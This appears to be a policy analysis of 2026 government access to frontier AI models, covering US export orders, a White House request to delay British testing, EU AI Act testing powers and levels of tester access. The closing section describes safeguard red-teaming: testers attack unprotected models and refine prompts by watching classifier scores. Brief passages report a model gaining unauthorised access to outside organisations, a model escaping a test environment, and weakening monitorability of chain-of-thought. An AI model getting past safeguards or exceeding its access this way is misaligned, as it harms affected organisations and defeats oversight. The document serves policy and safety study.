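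OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. According to Axios, it had also told the government that such reviews were not sustainable. The first of the withheld government emails about trusted partners is dated 25 June, the day before the launch, so it probably concerned either the launch or the return of Mythos 5.

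On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The restriction had lasted at least 12 days. It is unclear what officials did in that time. They may have run their own tests, waited for the partners to find flaws, or mainly needed time to agree among themselves. The word "previewed" could mean anything from a slide presentation to full access for government testers. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI received no publicly known order, so legally it had agreed to a request.

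### Was this licensing?

Conner argued that the export order, the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together amount to a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". In his view, the administration now sets the standards for the most capable models, helps choose who gets them early and decides when the public gets them, all without a law from Congress. He returned to the argument in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

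Some of the best evidence for this comes from officials. One told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration before release. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which additional partners could have Mythos 5, even though it no longer needed a licence to add them.

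Officially, developers do not need the White House's approval. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, and officials described the export controls as a last resort against one company over one fault. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler called the controls a step towards objective standards for reviewing models across government. The official position is correct as a description of the law, since no published rule required either company to apply for permission, and Anthropic had put Fable on sale without a licence.

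Conner's account more accurately describes how the two companies had to behave that summer. A developer with a model as capable as Mythos would have been reckless to release it in July 2026 over the government's objection. But the evidence covers only two companies and about a month, and little of it applies to developers of weaker models, which officials did not regard as a comparable threat.

"Licensing" may make the arrangement sound more orderly than it was. A licence normally has published conditions and gives the holder some assurance that the permission will last. If Anthropic did have explicit approval to release Fable, the approval protected it for three days. This is why some of the loudest complaints came from people who want the government to have more formal power. Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models, according to Just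 Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe models but wanted a law with clear procedures. Conner also accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and court review. The senators asked for criteria, notice and a way to appeal.

### Access, refusal and the power to stop a release

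The licensing argument is about who controls a release, and its implications for testers' access are less direct. It helps to separate what a company could legally refuse, how refusing would hurt it, and what the government could do without any access.

Government access to both companies' models was still legally voluntary. Until 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, officials had pointed to no law that required Anthropic to let testers in or to take Fable down at 1 p.m., and the company was legally free to refuse. From then on, the order threatened penalties for serving foreign nationals. OpenAI also could have opened GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any publicly known order.

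Refusing hurt Anthropic's business, though, because Fable was unavailable for nearly three weeks while the company, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, was preparing to sell shares to the public. But this happened because Anthropic kept a model on sale, after it had already given the government access. Neither case shows what would happen to a company that refused to let officials test a model. Kessler's warning suggests that it might face an export order too, and a cautious company would probably assume so.

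Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, however, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. A developer that shows officials a dangerous ability may give them grounds for a ban. Fable's case doesn't directly support this fear, because the warning that prompted the order came from Amazon, but companies might reasonably worry that their own disclosures could lead to the next ban.

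Officials had tested Fable, but the government could also have stopped it without testing. An "is informed" letter does not require a technical evaluation. By Kessler's account, it also doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as an ordinary licence application does. Lutnick could have signed the same letter based on Amazon's report alone.

The export order stopped Fable in the United States only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones at a few hours' notice. A developer that had already checked its users' nationality could have kept the model running for Americans, and the department would have had no obvious way to stop it under export law.

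## The US request to keep new models from British testers

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had tested them. Anthropic had already released one model that month without a British test. The White House reportedly dropped the request in October, after a British minister lobbied against it. The obstacle was the US government, which had no part in the institute's arrangements with the companies. Britain had no public quarrel with either company at the time.

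### A release without a British test

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, like the pair Anthropic released in June. Fable 5.1 went on general sale, while only vetted people and organisations could use Mythos 5.1 directly.

About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before releasing it. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time the company had bypassed the institute. That overlooks Claude 3, which Anthropic released in early 2024 before the institute could test it, but the Mythos 5.1 release was a clear break with the company's cooperation since then. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of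 US organisations" and that it was working with the American government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

British staff could use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but they could learn little from it about how well the underlying model can hack. In Anthropic's own cyber tests, Fable's classifiers made it perform almost exactly like an older model, Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 performed far better. When Anthropic gave it known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed, it wrote a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts, up from 221 for Mythos 5.

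The institute also lost its chance to influence the safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave government testers prototypes of its safeguards before deploying them. Ticong (2026) notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that findings from those tests led Anthropic to change its safeguards, and that a later review comes too late to prompt such changes before launch. Anthropic did let another outside group, METR, test Mythos 5.1.

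The official British response was mild. The Cabinet Office told the Financial Times that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported a British statement that the country would keep testing the most advanced models. Both statements could be true even if the institute had no access to the most capable model Anthropic had released. But Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears among others in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

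### The request and the reason for it

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) has the fullest account of the official's comments. The official said the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners. Asked why the United States should go first, the official answered, "Because they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

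A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, and Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

The security reason has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find them in American government systems too, and officials would like to fix those before anyone else can look for them. Each extra group of testers is also another place from which a model could leak. But a few vetted British testers pose a much smaller risk than a commercial launch, so the argument supports at most a short delay that ends before the model goes on sale.

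The official's claim about a standing policy is harder to assess. The American government and the British institute had both attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch. The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release in early September, as Jones reported, even though OpenAI rated that model's cyber abilities as "critical". Both facts are consistent with a policy of American testing first, if the Americans had finished in time, but not with a general ban on sharing with Britain.

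*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, reads Executive Order 14409 as giving the American government an exclusive preview. If the British testing institute counts as one of the order's trusted partners, the September request applied this US-first sequence to an ally.

How much testing time Britain loses depends on how a company plans its launch. Suppose American testers have a model throughout September, selected partners get it on 1 October and the public gets it on 15 November. British testers who start on 1 October still have 45 days before the public launch, enough for their deepest round of tests. If the company instead sells the model to everyone on 1 October, they have no time before release, even though nobody has refused them access outright. The request, as Politico reported it, had no time limit, so the wait could last as long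 as the American review.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering these models and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. Neither company responded when he asked for confirmation.

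### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give Britain models before release without coming into conflict with it, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which also draws on the Telegraph, credits the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the companies whose unreleased models the institute could test again. Politico had named only the first two, so either the original request was wider than Politico knew or the reversal covered every leading developer.

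Some parts of this story have better support than others.

| Claim | Source | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Britain lacked access to Mythos 5.1 | Financial Times | The institute's director acknowledged it |
| The White House asked companies to wait | Politico | A British official, to Bloomberg |
| The request was why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 | Politico, as an inference; Butcher, as a fact | Anthropic declined to comment |
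| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph | The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not replied to Reuters by 12 October |

The request was probably linked to Mythos 5.1, but Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to it. The company's announcement supports this, because Anthropic was coordinating with the American government over who else could have the model. The restriction affected more than Britain. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* mentions a Bloomberg report that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, did not have the model either.

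But Ticong pointed out that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and the British institute tested that model anyway. American policy may not have been the only thing that had changed by September. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations after an incident in a British test of Mythos 5 in July, so it may have had its own reason to hold back the next model.

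It is also unclear how long the interruption lasted. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts it at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The system card for Mythos 5.1 is dated 40 days before the Telegraph's report, and any British test before release would have had to start even earlier. But the institute was testing GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the interruption may have begun at different times for the two companies.

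The terms of the reversal matter more than its exact date. The American government may have agreed that both countries could test at the same time. It may instead have insisted on still testing first but promised to finish sooner, in which case British testing would be delayed whenever an American review overran. Neither Butcher nor The Straits Times gives any terms or names a model that the institute received as a result.

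### How a third government can end access

A company's home government can suspend the company's agreement with a foreign government without being a party to it. The British institute gets a model because the company chooses to share it, but the company depends on Washington. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July Washington was helping to decide who could have the most capable models. The company can legally refuse a White House request, but it has to consider what officials might do to its next launch.

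The companies also had little to gain by refusing. Switching off Fable 5 in June cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of sales, so it had good reason to resist when officials first called. Withholding a model from British testers costs a company almost no revenue. A mild request can therefore be enough to stop foreign testing, even if stopping a product launch takes a legal order.

Britain had few grounds for objecting, because the two governments' 2024 memorandum gave the institute no right to unreleased models. The White House broke no promise in it by asking companies to wait. The Americans could have made up for some of the lost access by using the memorandum to pass on their own results. But Britain would then have learned only what American testers chose to look for and share, with no independent check on either.

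Being an ally does not guarantee an exemption. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the June export order shut out even cyber defenders from partner countries.

### Fragile access, sturdy relationship

One reason to see British access as fragile is that it was interrupted without any publicly known order, and no reason was published until a journalist asked for one. Keegan McBride, director of science, technology and AI policy at the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". According to The Next Web's summary, he argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and so sees institutes that depend on early access to American models differently. He thought any British strategy that relied on the testing institute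 for more than another two years was "unserious".

The opposite case rests on the speed of the reversal. If the Telegraph was right, one minister's lobbying reversed a White House policy in less than three weeks, without a law, a public threat or any reported concession. The American official had also described the policy as a matter of who goes first, which is easier to negotiate than a refusal to share. American companies also lose the institute's help when the British are shut out. Its testers had found weaknesses that Anthropic then fixed, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

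These two readings are mostly about different things. The working relationship between the institute and the companies looks sturdy, since neither side announced an end to it and the companies still had practical reasons to cooperate. But the interruption in access came from a decision in Washington rather than a failure of that relationship. Washington also made the decision to reverse it, and officials there could change course again with the next model. A quick recovery is also less reassuring when companies release models every few weeks. At least four models from the two companies came out between 1 September and 11 October, and restoring access afterwards does not let the institute test any of them before launch.

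Britain's success in October is good evidence that it can recover access when the two governments are on reasonable terms. President Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had met at the United Nations two days before the story broke. Britain's success is much weaker evidence of what would happen during a trade dispute, or if American officials believed that a particular model was too dangerous to leave the country.

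### Whether a British law would have helped

A British statute requiring developers to give the institute access before selling a frontier model in Britain could have helped Anthropic resist a request. Anthropic could have told the White House that it was legally bound to share Fable 5.1 and would lose British customers if it delayed. Officials would then have had to drop the matter or issue a formal order, with a stated legal basis that someone could challenge in court.

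The statute would have done much less against an order like the one in June. A company facing conflicting British and American laws would almost certainly obey the American one, because its headquarters, most senior staff and main computing resources are within reach of American courts. It could comply with both only by not selling the model in Britain. That would keep an untested product off the British market, but British officials would still not know what the model could do, and attackers elsewhere might be using it against British targets.

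A rule tied to sales would have achieved even less for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering direct access only to American organisations and so had no British launch to delay. Parliament could write a broader duty that applied to any company doing business in Britain, whether or not it sold the model there. Ministers could then penalise Anthropic through its other products, but they would be punishing a company for following its own government's wishes, and Britain might lose those products as well. Google DeepMind is the most promising target for such a law because it is based in London, although its American parent would face the same pressure from Washington.

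The government's first legislative plans after the reversal did not address this problem. According to Butcher, Narayan was preparing amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the duty of critical infrastructure operators to report AI-related security breaches. Officials would learn about attacks that had already happened, but the institute would gain no right to access unreleased models.

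Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of AI testing firms and to research problems such as how to trace what AI agents have done. That would keep the institute useful during another interruption, but it would not replace a test of the missing model. The American government could come closer to that by promising, for example, to let British testers start at the same time as its own, or to finish its review within a fixed number of days. Such a promise would probably be no more enforceable than the 2024 memorandum, but it would politically bind the government that interrupted the access, which no agreement between Britain and a company can do.

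## Access that a law can compel

The European Union has the kind of law that Britain has only discussed. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine the developer for refusing. The power covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. It lets testers see far more than the published terms of any voluntary agreement provide for, but it may not apply until the model is on sale.

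### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act gives the Commission two ways to learn about a model. Article 91, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), lets it request the documents that developers must keep and anything else it needs to check their compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, gives two grounds for a test:

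- The Office can check whether a developer is complying with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It can investigate EU-wide risks from the most capable models, particularly after a formal alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

Only the first ground depends on an earlier request for information, so the second is probably quicker in an emergency.

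The Commission can demand access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send prompts to a model and receive its replies, and through other technical means, including source code. Article 92 does not mention the weights, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the powers took effect, includes them in the access that testers may get. Testers may also get access to the computers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they use it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company must not impose limits that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off any logging of what the testers do.

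This covers much of what the British testers wanted after their first year, including a version without safeguards if the company's staff have one. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model, so if Anthropic sold Fable 5.1 in the EU, the Commission could arguably have demanded the unrestricted version that British testers lacked in September.

Each demand must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline and the possible fine. The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. In judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. That could exclude some of the best-qualified testing firms, because developers are their usual customers. A developer can object to an expert but cannot choose one.

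The maximum fine for refusing access is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Article 101 sets the same maximum for refusals as for other breaches by these developers, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026, in Lawfare) gives a lower maximum for refusals, of 1% or €7.5 million. The Digital Omnibus, a recent package of amendments to the Act, left Article 92 unchanged.

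### Whether the power reaches unreleased models

When the powers took effect, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission could evaluate models before release. The Act does not clearly support this. It applies to companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU, and its definition of such a model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Another clause excludes testing and development before that point.

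*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the evaluation group Apollo Research, makes the best case for a wider reading. It relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which counts a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Companies usually connect the models they give their staff to tools, code and computing power, which makes each model part of a system. If staff in a European office then use the system, the developer has arguably put it into service in the EU, even if no customer ever sees it. On this reading, the Commission could demand access months before a public launch, but the company's earlier tests and experiments would still not be covered.

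This argument has two weaknesses. First, the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for outsiders and do not affect people's rights. A company would try to use that exemption for a model that only helps its engineers. Second, Pistillo says of a different recital that a preamble cannot override the articles of an EU law. A court could apply that principle against his reading, since the articles apply the Act to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. He calls the question open, and the narrow reading seems somewhat more likely to prevail.

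Once a model meets, or is expected to meet, the training threshold of 10²⁵ operations, its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Officials may therefore know that a powerful model exists well before they can insist on testing it. The July regulation also lets the Commission take urgent measures to keep a model off the market. But the Commission first needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act, which is hard to get for a model it has not examined.

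If the narrow reading is right, compelled access can come later than voluntary access. Suppose a company gives British testers a model on 1 September and puts it on sale in the EU on 1 October. The Commission cannot demand access before 1 October. If it then takes three weeks to consult the board and issue its decision, and gives the company two weeks to comply, the Commission's testers start on 5 November, 65 days after the British. The law sets neither period, so the real delay could be shorter or longer. The delay would be longer if the company launched in Europe last. Bertuzzi (2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*) expects that some advanced models may arrive there a few weeks after other markets because of the Act.

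### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most capable models had to answer extra questions about how they handle large-scale risks. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

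In October, Virkkunen disclosed requests for information sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. They followed OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had used Article 92 to demand access to any model.

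The October inquiry could help settle how early the Act applies. It raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), and legal experts disagree on the answer. In September, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, was confident that the Act gave the Commission enough power. He told reporters that it could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall them (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). But a company can withdraw or recall a model only after supplying it to someone.

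### Laws that require reports without access

Under American rules, companies have mostly had to describe their models rather than hand them over. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their own safety tests, but it gave officials no right to test the models themselves. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government collect information from industry.

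President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The voluntary agreements of 2024 survived the change of president, though they were later renegotiated. A legal duty is therefore not always more durable than a promise. A president can end a duty that rests on an executive order without the vote in Congress needed to repeal a statute.

California's SB 53 is clearer than the EU Act about models that a company has not released. As Pistillo notes, it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state can therefore learn about a model before release, but only through the company's summaries of those assessments, and it has no right to test the model. The European Commission can examine a model thoroughly, though perhaps not until it is on sale.

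### Bills that would go further

The American bill that comes closest to doing this is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. Developers could not deploy an advanced model without taking part, and officials could ask for its code, training data and weights. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

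Industry leaders were asking for much less at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. By June 2026 he was calling for mandatory outside testing.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, focuses on disclosure and auditing. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size, including risk-management frameworks and published descriptions of models. The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the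 draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire private auditors certified by CAISI. The auditors would have checked whether companies met the transparency rules, which is a narrower job than testing what a model can do.

Auditors may hesitate to criticise a client who pays them. To address this, the FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report every year on whether the auditors remain independent, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The post also describes a duty to report serious incidents, such as losing control of a model, within 72 hours. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill since it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

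The AI Kill Switch Act came out on the same day. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Homeland Security secretary could order a company to do so. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that officials could intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. These powers cover shutting a system down, and officials without their own access to it would depend on the company or on outside victims to learn that something had gone wrong. This bill had not become law either. All three will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

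Even a bill that required a government test before every release might achieve little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block a launch. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. For example, if CAISI had 30 days for each test and enough staff for two tests at a time, and five companies submitted models in the same week, three could release them without a completed test and still comply with the law. The institute concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI could keep pace with every frontier release.

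In Britain, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but ministers had not introduced an AI bill by early December 2026. A bill that copied the EU Act could give the British institute a right to test models only at a later stage than it often tests them now by agreement. To avoid that, Parliament would have to apply the duty before a model goes on sale, for example when the developer's staff begin using it.

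### Why compel access

The simplest reason to compel access by law is that companies can otherwise refuse it, as several effectively did to Britain in the spring of 2024. A refusal also hurts the companies that cooperate. If one developer delays a launch for two weeks so that testers can finish, a rival that refuses testing can use those two weeks to take the developer's customers. A law that applies to both removes this advantage.

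Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand access to any large developer's models. This includes Meta, which declined to sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice on how to comply with the Act. Christoph points out that companies outside the code should expect more requests for information than those that signed it. The Commission also chooses which models to evaluate, so some developers may face many more tests than others.

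A statute can also protect companies from the government. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the American voluntary process as uncertain for both sides. If the 30 days run out before officials finish testing, the developer can apparently release its model anyway, but it may fear legal or financial retaliation. A law could specify what happens in that case. It could also limit favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, but not the other's. Published criteria would make this harder, and a rival could ask a court to enforce them.

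Court review of a contested case can take months or years, though, so a developer might win only after the model was obsolete. The ruling would still be useful in the next dispute, because both sides would know how far the power extends.

### What compulsion costs

Britain argued in 2023 that a law would take too long, and that argument looks stronger now. The EU passed its Act in 2024, but the Commission's power to demand access began only in August 2026. By then the British institute had been testing unreleased models for more than two years. A government can combine voluntary and compulsory access. From August 2025, a year before its enforcement powers began, the Commission expected developers to work informally with the AI Office.

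Informal cooperation may become harder once the officials a company cooperates with can also fine it. An engineer who shows British testers a serious flaw is helping an institute that cannot punish the company, but an engineer who shows the Commission the same flaw might be giving it evidence for a case. The company's lawyers would probably want to approve every conversation. The Act allows for a structured dialogue before a formal demand, and a Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A stronger remedy would be to keep testers separate from the officials who decide on fines and restrict what the testers can pass on, but those officials would then sometimes not hear about a dangerous breach that the testers had found.

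A company could also obey the law while giving as little help as possible. It could hand over a version that works poorly with tools, as the early o1 did, and leave testers to find the faults. The European rule against impeding an evaluation would cover deliberate obstruction, but it is much harder to prove that a company's engineers could have been more helpful. Voluntary access has an advantage here if the company wants to cooperate.

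Wider access also creates more opportunities for theft, especially if testers get the weights. The July regulation requires outside experts to keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols. Testers can also work on the company's own computers, which avoids making another copy of the weights. Switching off the logs stops the developer from learning what the Commission tests for, but it could also stop the developer from noticing that someone had stolen a tester's password. An independent security team could keep the logs and show them to the company only after a suspected breach.

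Staffing limits what any of these powers can achieve. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began. Politics may limit them further. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi the danger was that Washington would treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. If the Commission expected tariffs in return, it might hesitate to demand an American company's weights, even if the regulation allows it.

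The Constitution would also shape a US law on access. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest records to police on demand, because owners couldn't get a neutral review of the demand before facing a penalty for refusing. Congress could meet this objection by letting developers challenge a demand before they face a penalty, with a short deadline so that the challenge doesn't use up the testing period.

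Trade secrets raise a separate problem. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that they can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it takes them. But it also held that a company that submits secret data to get permission to sell a pesticide, knowing how officials may use the data, cannot claim compensation for that use. This reasoning would support a law with clear terms that made testing a condition of selling a model. It would offer much less support for requiring tests of a model that a company keeps for its own staff, because the company would not be asking the government for permission to sell it.

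## What testers learn from deeper and earlier access

The European Commission can demand nearly every kind of access that a developer's own staff have, whereas most of the testing that the British and American institutes described in 2024 needed only prompts and replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for deeper access, using terms borrowed from software security. Testers with black-box access can only send a system inputs and study its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the system's inner workings, including the weights, and train the model further. Grey-box access is anything between the two. The paper also coined "outside-the-box" access for information about how a developer built and uses a system, such as its training data and the results of internal tests.

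A major objection to black-box testing is that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. What they find therefore depends on what they think to ask, and a rare failure may never appear. They also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside audits of the leading private models had gone little further than black-box testing.

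### From the product to the weights

Testers who have the product as sold learn what customers will be able to get from it, including whether the safeguards stop ordinary attempts at misuse. They don't learn why a model failed to do something dangerous. Suppose two models each answer 3 of 100 questions about making a pathogen. The first may know the other 97 answers but refuse to give them, while the second knows almost nothing. The first would be far more dangerous if someone found a jailbreak.

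Officials can tell the two cases apart by testing a version with the safeguards removed. If the first model then answers 80 questions and the second answers 4, they know which one depends on its safeguards. But testing this version can't show how well those safeguards work. In UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the models had to break into a realistic company network with no planted weaknesses. Both succeeded with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the result doesn't show what a customer could do with either model.

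*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts even access to an unprotected version of a model as black-box, because testers only send it prompts. The label therefore covers testing both with and without protections, which answer quite different questions.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Testers who can read this full text, known as the chain of thought, can often tell whether a model refused a task or failed at it, and may catch it planning something it never did. But the text is an incomplete record of how the model reached its decision, and may leave out what mattered most. It may also become less useful, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-deployment tests that several of the properties that make monitoring possible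 are weakening.

Fine-tuning access lets testers train the model on their own examples, which can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't. It also shows what customers could train the model to do if the developer sells fine-tuning, or what anyone could if the developer publishes the weights. But training can also add new abilities. If a model starts giving useful answers about pathogens after training on 5,000 such answers, testers have to work out whether the training added that ability or revealed one the model already had.

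Even a partial view of a model's internals helps testers find rare behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and then picks one. Suppose it should answer "no" to a certain request but has a 1 in 200 chance of answering "yes". Testers who ask 100 times will probably see only "no", yet a million such requests from customers would produce about 5,000 wrong answers. Testers who can see the probabilities would find the 1 in 200 chance on the first attempt.

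Testers who have the weights can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt would push the model most strongly towards a forbidden answer. They can also use probes, which are tools that look for internal patterns that accompany behaviour such as lying. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that allows all this without handing over the weights. Testers run whatever calculations they like on the developer's computers but can't copy the model.

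Testers who have the weights still need training records to understand how a model came to behave as it does, such as records of how much of the data dealt with dangerous subjects and which methods the developer used to make the model safe.

### Safeguard testing in 2025

The most concrete evidence that deeper access helps comes from work on safeguards, which OpenAI and Anthropic both described on 12 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May. The institute had access to a helpful-only model, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, the company's internal rules on what to block, and the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so that testers could attack the others separately, which avoids one of the problems with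 black-box testing.

The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its monitors, product settings and enforcement in response. By the end, testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system. Their attempts also set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack worked.

Anthropic gave British and American testers several versions of a model, from one with no protection to one with all its safeguards. They could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then adapt it to each better-protected one. They could also see the scores that Anthropic's classifiers gave each prompt, instead of learning only that a classifier had blocked it. They might see, for example, that a change of wording had cut the score from 0.9 to 0.6, and keep working in that direction. One of the attacks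 they found led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of closing a single gap.

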